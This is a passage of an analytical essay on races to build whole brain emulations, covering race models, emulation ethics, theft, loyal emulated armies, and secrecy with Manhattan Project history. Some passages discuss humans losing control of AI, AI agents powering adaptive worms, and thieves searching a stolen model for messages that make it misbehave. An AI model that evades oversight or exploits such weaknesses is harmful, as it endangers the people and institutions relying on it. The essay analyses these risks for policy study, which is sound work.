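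Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increased the danger. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level whether the race is close or easy. Ignorance is always safest in their model, but full disclosure can be safer than partial knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. They also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need to agree on a slower pace.

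### What a hurried emulation project might skip

The model represents safety as a number, but in an emulation project it would be a series of slow tasks, of which working up through animals is probably the slowest. Inverse reported that Sandberg expects the earliest attempts to use animals with well-defined nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by mice. A team that went straight from flies to people would save the years that mice take, but it would discover faults in a human emulation that it could have found earlier in mice.

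Animal work also raises ethical problems. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy, by which researchers would judge the treatment of a virtual animal by comparing it with the real one. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalls turning off his office computer and wondering whether he had just killed the neural network running on it. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was crushing as he walked across the floor, but that a sufficiently complex one might deserve care. Following the principle would slow a laboratory down, because researchers would have to consider what an emulated mouse might experience each time they restarted a faulty emulation.

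A team also has to compare the emulation with the original person. Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so the team must test the person's memory, reasoning and reactions before the scan, then give the emulation the same tests. A military project that wanted a code-breaker might test only code-breaking.

An emulation could pass such a test and still be confused, frightened or in pain, perhaps because a brain chemical was modelled wrongly or a sense was missing. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have rights and yet a life not worth experiencing, or might be unable to express its wishes. He also asked when its makers should switch it off, and whether they should store it indefinitely instead. Finding out whether an emulation is distressed would take repeated trial runs and people trained to recognise mental illness, and a team that found a problem might have to change the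 model.

Before any of this, a volunteer would need to consent to the scan and to what may happen to the copies, including editing and deletion. A copy might later disagree with what the volunteer signed. A project in a hurry could treat one signature as covering every copy forever, or it could scan people who cannot freely refuse, such as prisoners. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski, who discusses Sandberg's work, treats the vulnerability of emulated minds as a problem in its own right and considers different remedies for humanlike and animal-like minds.

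The remaining job is computer security. Keeping emulations on machines with no outside connection makes them harder to steal or tamper with, but also harder to work on, especially for a team spread over several sites.

Not all of these jobs trade off against speed as *Racing to the Precipice* assumes. Comparing the copy with the original is partly debugging, and a team that skipped it might not know whether it had succeeded. Good security protects the team's lead. Consent and tests for distress mainly benefit the emulation, so a team gives up least by dropping them. A hurried project would probably drop those first, and a careless project with no rivals might do the same. Rivalry gives a team one more excuse, but removing the rivals wouldn't make a team seek consent or test for distress.

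### Who suffers from a failure

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. This assumption makes sense for an AI that nobody can control, but a failed emulation might ruin only the people who built it and leave their rival free to carry on.

It is easy to change the model to allow for this. Suppose the leader's failure leaves the follower with prospects worth v, while the follower's own failure would still leave it with nothing. The same steps as before give a safety level for the leader of

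s = (Δ + v) / (e + v)

With a gap of 0.2, enmity of 1 and v = 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to about 0.47. The follower has less reason to take risks because it can wait for a careless leader to fail, so the leader can be more careful.

This suggests that a race to emulation would be less reckless than the models of AI races imply, if "safety" means the chance that the project works. The conclusion doesn't extend to the safety of the emulated person, because no team's payoff includes that person's suffering.

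### Races that last for years

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, then one team wins and the race ends. An emulation project would take many years. Teams could change course along the way, and their work might earn money well before anyone finished.

Abraham and colleagues extend their two-country game to cover this. In each round there is a probability p that nobody succeeds, and the countries then collect whatever their partial progress has earned. If each country commits to one approach for the whole race, caution is stable when careful work earns more per round than rushing by at least

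((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

With the numbers from the first table, the part in square brackets equals 1. If the chance of success each round is 50%, careful work must earn 1 more than rushing. If the chance is 10%, an advantage of 0.11 is enough. When countries can also punish a betrayal by rushing forever afterward, and success is remote, it is enough for mutual care to earn more along the way than mutual haste.

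Because human emulation is such a distant goal, the by-products of pursuing it may matter more than emulation itself. It is hard to say whether this favours caution. Careful brain mapping might yield better medicine, but a country that rushes could be the first to sell AI based on what it learns.

Teams that can watch each other may also be able to stop together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point. If the news takes too long to arrive, both may continue until a disaster occurs. Low trust is just as dangerous, because a firm that expects its rival never to stop gains little by stopping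 itself.

Armstrong and colleagues studied a different kind of information, which is why their finding seems to be the opposite of this one. A laboratory that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but if it learns that the rival has stopped, it has a reason to stop too. Someone monitoring an emulation race would ideally report whether each laboratory was keeping to an agreed limit and say as little as possible about how good its models were.

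That may be difficult in practice, because warnings reveal progress. For example, a laboratory that reported signs of distress in its emulated mouse would reveal that it had emulated a mouse. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines a laboratory that is more likely to find evidence of a dangerous capability if it has reached a technical milestone. A rival that hears the warning infers that the laboratory has probably reached the milestone, and if the rival thinks it can still catch up, it has reason to invest sooner.

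In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause and restart, so a leader can wait for safety research to catch up. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable pattern among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. At middling risk, racing and waiting are both stable, and at high risk only waiting is. When safety research has just kept up, two evenly matched firms do better by waiting if the yearly risk exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. For example, if racing adds five percentage points a year, the risk has to be above about 5% a year. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

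In the model, a disaster is an event that ends both firms' profits. By that definition, an emulation race could count as low-risk even if it produced thousands of tormented copies, and in the model everybody races when risk is low.

A government can also misjudge which game it is in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the claim that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. They think that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. Someone reading the first payoff table treats the rival's choice as fixed and so misses the second effect.

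In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country could lose the race, that the race could start a war and that humans could lose control of AI. They argue that racing leaves less time for safety research, diverts money from it and makes it harder for rivals to work on it together. The risks of defeat and war apply to emulation almost unchanged. Loss of control would take a different form, because an emulation would begin with the goals and attachments of a particular human. The danger would come later, if its loyalties shifted or if hurried engineers altered its mind to make it work harder.

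Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if the other were clearly about to gain a decisive lead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models such a contest. In the simplest version, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes plausible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

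## Scenario studies: military use, theft and first strikes

A game theory model can show that two rivals have reason to attack each other, but it leaves out who would steal what and why an emulated army might behave differently from a human one. Scenario writers try to fill these gaps by taking a property of emulations, such as easy copying, and working out how a conflict might go if people exploited it. Some of these scenarios don't require emulation, because AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, already share several of the same properties.

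Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) built four scenarios from two uncertainties: how cooperative the culture around emulation would be, and whether engineers could make tiny probes that collect data from neurons inside a living brain. The probes could matter a good deal to a military. An army that wanted copies of its best general would lose the general with present scanning methods, but could keep the general if the probes were harmless.

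### Stolen computers

Eckersley and Sandberg asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. Much of their answer concerns computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processing time in practice, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily steal that time.

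Thieves now use stolen processing time mostly to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. With a working emulation, they could use it to run emulated engineers or hackers. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explained why this would change who holds power. Today, a billionaire who leads badly will build a bad organisation however much he spends. An emulation could turn extra resources into copies of itself that share its goals, so a thousand times the resources might give it a thousand times the capacity.

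A state's strength now depends partly on its population, which nobody can steal quickly. If much of its workforce were emulations running in data centres that an intruder could take over, neither the state nor its rivals would know how strong it would be a week later. Each would also have a reason to seize the other's machines before losing its own.

However, a thief would need suitable computers to run a stolen emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia AI chips, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. The neurons in an emulation constantly exchange signals, so the chips also need fast links between them, which a million hijacked laptops scattered around the world would lack. The thief would have to take over a large data centre and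 keep control of it, and its owner would probably notice.

An AI agent needs far fewer chips than a brain emulation, so even small thefts are worthwhile. If processing time is easy to steal, people who use AI agents will be able to benefit from stealing it long before anyone can steal enough to run an emulated workforce.

### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Eckersley and Sandberg's question about security therefore already matters. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists features of computer networks that bear on it. People built the networks and can change them, which should help defenders. But the networks are too complex for anyone to understand fully and have inherent vulnerabilities, and attackers can easily copy one another's tools. The paper also lists an overall advantage for attackers as a feature of these networks.

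The low-impact, reversible effects of cyber attacks have probably helped to keep the peace, since a government whose websites go down for a day has little reason to start a war. Emulation would weaken that restraint, because the victims of an attack might be emulated people, and no one can take back a copy of a person once a thief has distributed it.

AI agents can now find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them and write repairs. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) concludes that such agents make adaptive worms possible. A worm is a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. A traditional worm uses a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by fixing the flaws it exploits. An adaptive worm could search for other flaws. If it could also run its AI on the machines it captured, each capture would give it more computing power for the next. This is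 quite close to the dangerous case that Eckersley and Sandberg described, but it doesn't involve emulation.

Defenders can use the same agents, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own code for flaws before selling it, and it knows what the code is supposed to do. But a fix protects only the machines that have it installed.

Some flaws are also in the hardware, where software updates may not fix them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley sided with researchers who think that truly secure systems will require rebuilding computer hardware from scratch. One reason he gave is that chip designers give up security for efficiency, so an attacker can learn secrets from how long a device takes to run a program, how much power it draws or what radio signals it emits. The other is that computers contain many smaller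 computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has rigorously re-engineered them to withstand modern attacks. AI may help engineers design better chips, but replacing the world's existing ones would still take years.

The evidence from 2026 slightly favours Eckersley and Sandberg's dangerous case. An adaptive worm gives attackers a new weapon, but it doesn't show how well they would do against defenders with equally good AI. A race would make things worse. Eckersley noted that corporate AI researchers usually have an incentive to be first to solve a problem rather than to work on security, and an emulation project with a rival close behind would have the same incentive.

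### Sooner, slower and in the open

Eckersley and Sandberg think that opening up emulation technology would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They pointed to some arguments for the hopeful view and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free software. Eckersley's later remarks about hardware make that recommendation look premature. Publishing a working emulation design while the world still uses today's chips would be close to the combination that he and Sandberg warned about.

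They concluded, like Hanson, that developing emulation sooner is probably safer because slower processors would make the change more gradual. In May 2015, Eckersley added that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, might end before neuroscientists know enough to run an emulation. Further delay would then no longer make the first emulations much faster, so there would be less reason to hurry. Hurrying also leaves less time to rebuild insecure hardware. Whether sooner is safer therefore depends on whether the speed of computers or their security improves faster.

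Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how abrupt the change might be. He generated 100,000 random futures, each with a required level of detail, a trend in computing prices, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived when the last requirement was met. Computing power came last in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But the most likely bottleneck changed when Sandberg used a different set of historical computing prices, with neuroscience coming last in 51% of the futures and computing power in 32%.

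Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run at the breakthrough. If computing power was the last requirement to be met, the answer was one at most. Otherwise it could be enormous. The most concentrated half of his results lay below a thousand, but the highest quarter reached several billion, and he was unsure how seriously to take such extremes. He warned that if neuroscience came last, outsiders might have stopped watching after a long period without visible progress.

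Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation might also be safer if researchers scan brains before fully understanding them, because this would increase the initial population of emulations. They considered this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Sandberg's 2014 model offers one possible reason for it. If scanning comes last, he wrote, a few brains may serve as templates for many emulations. Earlier scans would let projects start with many different people, so no single person's loyalties or delusions would dominate.

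### An army copied from one person

Shulman thought the emulated population would become uniform because uniformity is useful. He called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and he described how a government could build one.

The government would test copies of a loyal volunteer, partly by observing their software directly, and save one that passed the tests to use as a template. Regularly resetting the copies to that template would keep them loyal. To improve the template, the government could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the others. It could also alter the software to mimic drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might work.

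The scheme relies on the copies accepting deletion. Shulman cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that she dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives might see deletion at the end of a shift as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, while someone who thinks she dies might still accept deletion out of duty. Shulman reasoned that a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to die a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

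The result would be an army or police force with no dissenters. It could even have one officer for every other resident. Shulman noted that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictators today have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. A dictator with a superorganism could test this in advance by putting a copy in front of a simulated crowd.

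In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulated worlds that they can't tell from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would suspect a test, so it would behave especially loyally. This could have horrifying results in a police force, where an officer ordered to shoot demonstrators might obey because she assumes they aren't real.

Resetting also has a military disadvantage, however. A soldier who starts every morning from the same saved state can't remember yesterday's battle, while the enemy can learn from it. Her commanders could leave her notes or save a new template after the battle, but the new template would remember the battle, so they would have to test its loyalty again. Uniformity may also be a weakness, because the same lie could fool every copy at once. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that identical, well-defended systems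 can be very hard to break into, but that a single break-in compromises all of them. He considered it an open question whether a varied population is safer.

Such armies may be too expensive to run for a while. At the rates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, one emulation working around the clock would cost about $175 million to $700 million a year. Even at the lower price, a force of 10,000 would cost $1.75 trillion a year. Shulman's billions of copies would require hardware thousands of times cheaper, or brains that turn out to be much simpler than expected.

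A government that wants uniform officials can partly meet that need with AI agents. Developers already run many copies of an AI model from one file, and each copy can start a task in the same state and be deleted afterwards. In May 2015, Eckersley warned Open Philanthropy that machine learning could make it easier for a surveillance agency to reconstruct a person's past. AI agents could read every citizen's messages without growing tired or sympathetic. An emulation would add a human character that its makers already know, and people have much more practice judging the loyalty of a person than that of an AI.

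### Accepting the loss of 90%

In Shulman's deterrence example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Superorganisms populate one, and self-concerned individuals populate the other. A surprise attack by either power would destroy the other completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

For a self-concerned person, attacking means a 90% chance of death. Suppose she values her current life at 1, and victory would raise that value to 1 + g if she survived. The attack is then worth 0.1 × (1 + g) to her, which is more than 1 only if g is above 9. Victory would have to make her life more than ten times as good, so deterrence works.

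Shulman argued that the deaths would be no worse for a superorganism than the deletions and replacements of an ordinary day. It could make new copies as soon as it had used the spoils of war to build new hardware. Recovery time depends on how fast its economy grows. An economy reduced to 10% of its former size needs about 3.3 doublings to recover, which would take a little over three months if it doubled every month, or about five years if it doubled every 18 months.

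Recovery alone doesn't make the war worthwhile. The superorganism would have kept doubling during those months if it had stayed at peace, so with the same growth rate, the war leaves it 3.3 doublings behind. It gains from the war only if growth runs into some limit, such as land or energy, and the conquered territory raises that limit. A strike that completely destroys the other side might leave little to capture except land and ore. A patient superorganism might still choose war, and so might one that feared attack.

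Shulman's example also implies, though he didn't say so, that a superorganism that seems almost certain to attack could provoke an attack by people whom the threat of retaliation would otherwise deter. Suppose the self-concerned power thinks there is a probability q that the superorganism will attack. Each of the power's people dies with probability q if it waits and 0.9 if it attacks first, so once q is above 0.9, attacking is safer even for people who want only to survive. Knowing this would give the superorganism a further reason to go first. Eckersley described the same kind of danger in May 2015, saying that emulations that fear other emulations may have an incentive to attack them first, and that the fighting may escalate in unanticipated ways.

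The example depends on the survivors being able to rebuild. Saved copies are useless without computers to run them, and a retaliating country could aim at chip factories and power stations. Hanson made the related point in 2016 that emulations need not fear death but would fear the destruction that war brings.

Emulation weakens nuclear deterrence only if the people who decide on war can also be restored from backups. If humans still govern the country, or still live there and have a say, retaliation kills them permanently. AI agents don't remove this risk. A government could send AI-controlled weapons into battle without risking its soldiers, and it might fight more small wars as a result, but it couldn't restore its cabinet or its voters from a backup, so nuclear retaliation should deter it about as well as it does now.

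### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman had underestimated the drawbacks of shared values and overestimated their benefits. He separated two arguments in Shulman's paper. The first is that evolution in general favours superorganisms, because coordination brings huge gains and shared values make it easier. The second is that emulations are especially well suited to forming superorganisms.

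Against the first argument, Hanson observed that both species and human organisations enforce loyalty mainly on small scales. A team or a firm shares values more closely than a nation does, and a nation more closely than the world. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may diverge as they do so. Finding and removing the differences could be expensive. Even perfect agreement about goals is compatible with poor coordination. (Two generals who both want to win the war can still send their troops down the same road.)

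Hanson thought that resetting emulations would stifle innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into a single mind. A template chosen for its average performance across all jobs might be much worse at each job than the best specialist. He also pointed out that evolution and culture have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. Pushing them further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

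Finally, Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more easily. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Keeping such a bargain would take less devotion than living for a superorganism. Emulations would need enforceable property rights in any case, since otherwise copies of somebody else could rob or enslave them. He concluded that Shulman had shown at most that emulated organisations might be somewhat larger than today's.

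These objections are strong against the idea that a superorganism would run the whole world, but much weaker against the possibility of a loyal army or secret police. A police force is a single organisation, much smaller than a civilisation, and a dictator may care more about obedience than innovation. Hanson accepted that all the workers doing a given range of tasks might be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that such copies would find it easier to agree on values. Contracts are also a poor substitute for shared values when the force exists to help a ruler break the law.

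### Commanders who can't keep up

If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, that time feels like 50 hours to an emulation running at 100 times human speed, and about three weeks to one running at 1,000 times. A country with an emulated general staff could debate, rehearse and revise its response before human leaders on the other side had begun to discuss theirs. Those leaders might then hand their decisions to machines or decide in advance to launch at the first warning, and either would make an accidental war more likely.

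The scenario depends on emulations being fast, and the first ones may not be. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a maximum of about five times human speed. At that rate, half an hour would feel like two and a half hours to an emulation. That would help in a crisis but wouldn't make human commanders irrelevant.

Much greater speed would create its own military problems. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to hold a normal meeting, because signals take time to travel. A very fast general staff would therefore be a compact target. He also thinks a physical body that such an emulation could control naturally would be about a millimetre tall. The emulation could plan a battle, but if it drove a tank, the tank would seem to respond extremely slowly.

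AI agents can already read and write much faster than people. In May 2015, Eckersley discussed the rule that a human must approve each attack by a military drone. He thought a strong norm of this kind might help but noted that a pilot could simply accept every target the drone proposed. A commander with ten seconds to approve an AI system's plan is in much the same position. The main risk is that governments will let machines act without waiting for a considered human decision, and they can make that mistake with or without emulations.

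### Deletion and captured copies

An attacker who breaks into a computer could erase an emulation without damaging the machine, then use the machine for something else. This might make emulations easier to assassinate than humans, who have bodyguards and don't run on networks. But the attacker would also have to find and destroy every backup. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so a victim restored from the latest copy might lose only a few minutes of memory. Eckersley advises keeping spare versions of critical systems in general on hardware with no outside connection, which would make destroying every backup very difficult. Deleting an AI agent is even less useful to an attacker, because its operator can usually start another from the same file.

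Theft looks more serious than deletion. It leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a backup can't reverse it. Each backup is also another copy to steal. Encryption helps while a file is in storage or in transit, but Eckersley told Open Philanthropy in May 2015 that cloud servers usually process data in unencrypted form. An emulation running on such a server would be exposed to theft. Engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted during processing, but he said nobody did because such machines are less convenient to work with.

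A captor could use a stolen copy for labour, as Hanson feared in 1994. He has since argued that slavery would bring little profit once competition has driven wages down close to the cost of hardware, which the owner would still have to pay. Slave labour would be most profitable early on, when a skilled emulation can still do work worth far more than its hardware costs. A race would also be most intense then, and a country that had fallen behind would have the most to gain from stealing the leader's emulated engineers.

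Interrogation would stay useful for longer. An interrogator can't undo mistakes made with a human prisoner, but could restore a stolen emulation from its file and start again as many times as necessary, and the emulation would never remember the earlier attempts. Hanson suggests that emulations might read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, and a captor could try this without the prisoner's consent.

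A captor could also use the copy to test deceptions. It could try a thousand false messages on a stolen copy of a defence minister, find one that made the copy order a retreat, then send that message to the minister herself. This would work only while the two remained similar. If the minister's government discovered the theft, it could change its codes and plans, but it couldn't easily change her character. It might have to remove her from office, or strike before the enemy could use what it had learned.

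The law might do little to protect a captured emulation. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* raises the possibility that the law would treat an emulation as a non-person that has no rights and can be destructively edited. A captor could then claim that the rules on treating prisoners of war didn't apply.

Part of this is possible with AI. Someone who steals an AI model can search in private for messages that make it misbehave, then use them against other copies of it. An AI can also imitate a minister from her speeches and letters, perhaps well enough to rehearse a negotiation or deceive her staff. But a stolen emulation of her would also know her passwords, her private doubts about the war and the names of her informants, which an AI would have to guess unless they were in its data.

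## Secrecy and openness: the arguments and the historical record

Nobody can take back a stolen emulation, so a project that expects theft has good reason to hide. It might also hide to keep its lead, because rivals who don't know which scanning method worked have to try several. Secrecy makes it harder to bomb the project's laboratory or break into its computers, because attackers have to find them first. And a team that plans to start and delete faulty copies of a person until one works may keep this secret to avoid review by an ethics committee.

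Secrecy harms both the project and people outside it. A small staff with security clearances will miss mistakes that other neuroscientists would have caught. The people the project scans lose most of their protection, since their families can't ask what happened to the copies and a court can't stop a practice that nobody has reported. Rivals can't judge how far ahead the project is, so they may assume the worst and hurry, or attack. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards openness, but only if owners could secure the computers that run emulations.

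In these arguments, a secret project and an open one are two ways to reach the same goal. In late 2026, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that both would do harm long before they reached it.

### Harmful until it succeeds

Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, made this argument in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He objects to the years of work leading up to a finished emulation, but not to the emulation itself. He thinks it would start out with human values and might improve its own mind enough to stop somebody else from building an AI that wipes out humanity.

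The surface of a brain is easier to reach than the core, and electrical signals that last milliseconds are easier to record than changes in gene activity that take hours. Scientists will therefore get some parts working in software before others. Benson-Tilsen counts almost any such success as a partial brain emulation, including an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, and he is just as worried about the tools for making one. AI developers could copy a working piece of cortex many times and train the result on whatever they liked. He roughly estimates that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem of brain emulation does harm.

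The emulation team might do some of the AI developers' work for them. If it couldn't measure how the neurons in some region change over a day, it could fill the gap with machine learning, adjusting the software until the whole system performed well. But many learning rules might perform well, and most would differ from the original person's. The emulation might resemble her for 30 seconds, then drift as the substitute rule took effect. By then, the team would have shown how to combine parts of a brain with machine learning, which is roughly what an AI company would want to know.

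A cautious team could leave out learning and model only the fast electrical signals. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would produce something that couldn't form new ideas or lasting memories, and would be about as useful as existing language models.

He also considers a sealed project, which would share nothing until it had a complete emulation, but finds it implausible because the work is so large and would take so many years. Staff change jobs and take methods with them, and outsiders who hear that something works know which approach to pursue. He sees a precedent in AI safety research, where he thinks the researchers who published their ideas sped up AI, while those who avoided the dangerous ideas never learned enough to make AI safe.

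Benson-Tilsen's main prediction, that AI developers will make good use of partial emulations, rests mostly on discoveries that he expects but nobody has made. He makes no strong claim that neuroscience has helped AI much so far, and he suggests that this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. He may be right, and the company Flourish is already looking for the brain's core algorithm. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, in which case partial emulations may not be useful to AI developers either.

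Benson-Tilsen replies that people who want emulation as a rescue from dangerous AI must believe that a human brain can do something important that AI can't. A successful project will at some point have put that ability into a computer, and others can then take it. This is a good reply to someone who wants emulations because they are intelligent, but it works less well against a government that wants them because it trusts them. A general who trusts a copy of her deputy gains something that an AI company has little use for.

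### Replies, and a case for drawing the map

One commenter objected that a sensible team would work up through animals first, and that an emulated mouse would not take over the world. Benson-Tilsen agreed about the mouse but worried that someone else would copy its cortex, enlarge it many times and train it. The same commenter pointed out that AI companies are advancing quickly without brain emulation. How much this matters depends on when AI reaches general human ability. Benson-Tilsen holds the unusual view that this is more likely to be over 20 years away than under. If it comes much sooner, partial emulations will probably arrive too late to speed it up.

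Another commenter thought Benson-Tilsen had judged the finished emulation too favorably. The commenter argued that people with great power over others have seldom treated them well, so an emulated person who kept improving her own mind would be dangerous even if the copy were perfect. Benson-Tilsen concedes some of this in the essay. Posting as TsviBT, he has also argued that a highly capable mind needs a source of knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. That seems to apply to an emulation that rebuilds itself, and nobody knows whether its original loyalties would survive.

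An emulation may be useful before it is complete. Benson-Tilsen was asked about teams of short-lived copies that each work for a fixed time and then hand over their notes. He guessed that copies lasting two minutes would achieve little, that five or ten hours might be enough and that a month probably would be, though he didn't put much weight on these numbers. His guesses suggest that "fully succeeds" is a matter of degree, and a defence ministry with one narrow job in mind might accept a less complete emulation than he would.

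The most developed reply separates mapping the brain from understanding how it learns. Steven Byrnes writes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem mostly do other things, including producing the innate drives behind hunger, fear and, he thinks, compassion. He wants researchers to understand the drives first and the learning algorithms much later, so that anyone who builds a brain-like AI will know how to make it care about people.

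A connectome might help with that order. Byrnes argues that a wiring map of the cortex mainly records what one brain has learned, and gives only indirect clues about how it learned it. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be much closer to what he wants to know, because those regions contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits that few researchers have tried to trace. In a 2026 reply to Benson-Tilsen, he estimated that there are a few thousand distinct groups of neurons to understand and that laboratories carefully describe about ten a year, a rate at which the job would take centuries.

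Byrnes agreed with Benson-Tilsen that a project aiming at complete human emulations would probably do harm. But he thought that thousands of existing studies of the cortex had already revealed most of what a map could show about learning. Benson-Tilsen was unpersuaded. He compared the choice to shopping on a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal but the buyer can't tell which car it is. He said too many people had promised a lot of safety in exchange for speeding up AI a little, and funders had been unable to tell who was right.

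Their dispute depends partly on whether the cortex holds a valuable secret. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still thinks it does, and he describes a fairly uniform learning algorithm that is more powerful than today's language models. If he is wrong, the map is both safer and less important than he claims.

Byrnes's plan also relies on secrecy. He thinks that once people understand the brain well enough to emulate it, they will also understand it well enough to build brain-like AI, which is normally easier. But if somebody already has a complete human connectome on a hard drive by then, he thinks very good secrecy and luck might allow a few years in which emulations exist and brain-like AI does not. He lists several ways this could fail. For example, memories might depend partly on gene activity inside neurons, which a wiring map misses, or AI builders might use artificial substitutes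 for parts that an emulation has to get right. A government could adopt the same plan for a worse reason, hoping to gain a decisive lead over other countries by being the only one with emulations for a few years.

Whether anyone could keep such a secret is partly a historical question. Four earlier contests give some idea.

### The atomic bomb

American physicists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the middle of 1942, German officials had decided not to attempt a bomb during the war, but the Americans didn't know that and went on racing Germany for more than two years. In November 1944, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg captured papers showing how little the Germans had achieved. The Manhattan Project continued, tested a bomb in July 1945 and supplied the two that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, three months after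 Germany's surrender.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that there was no German bomb. In his memoir *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Rotblat agreed to keep his reasons for leaving to himself, so his departure started no argument among his colleagues. An emulation project would also employ many people who were curious about whether their work would succeed or afraid for their careers. They would be less likely to stay in the hope of saving lives, because the bomb builders were in the middle of a world war and could name a date by which their work might end it.

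Secrecy about nuclear fission research failed against the Soviet Union almost from the start. In 1942, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. If emulation researchers suddenly stopped publishing, they would reveal their work in the same way, and governments can now use software to monitor thousands of journals for such gaps.

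Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on regular meetings where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem, because the work went faster that way. One of those staff, Klaus Fuchs, described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely followed that design. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies.

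This fits Benson-Tilsen's claim that a large technical project can't stay secret, since the openness that sped up work at Los Alamos also kept Fuchs well informed. But Fuchs leaked to one hostile government, which kept the information secret, while Benson-Tilsen is worried about leaks to a whole industry. Even with Fuchs's description, Soviet engineers needed four years to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. Someone who stole an emulation's file would already have the finished product and would need only a computer big enough to run it.

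The project also shows how a secret programme can treat its subjects. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its civilian successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported in 1995 that there was almost no sign that the patients had consented. It also published a 1947 instruction to withhold documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The war was over by then and no rival had a bomb, so the officials were acting to protect themselves, not out of haste. Someone whose brain a secret project had scanned would be in a weaker position than those patients, because the project could keep experimenting on copies after the person died.

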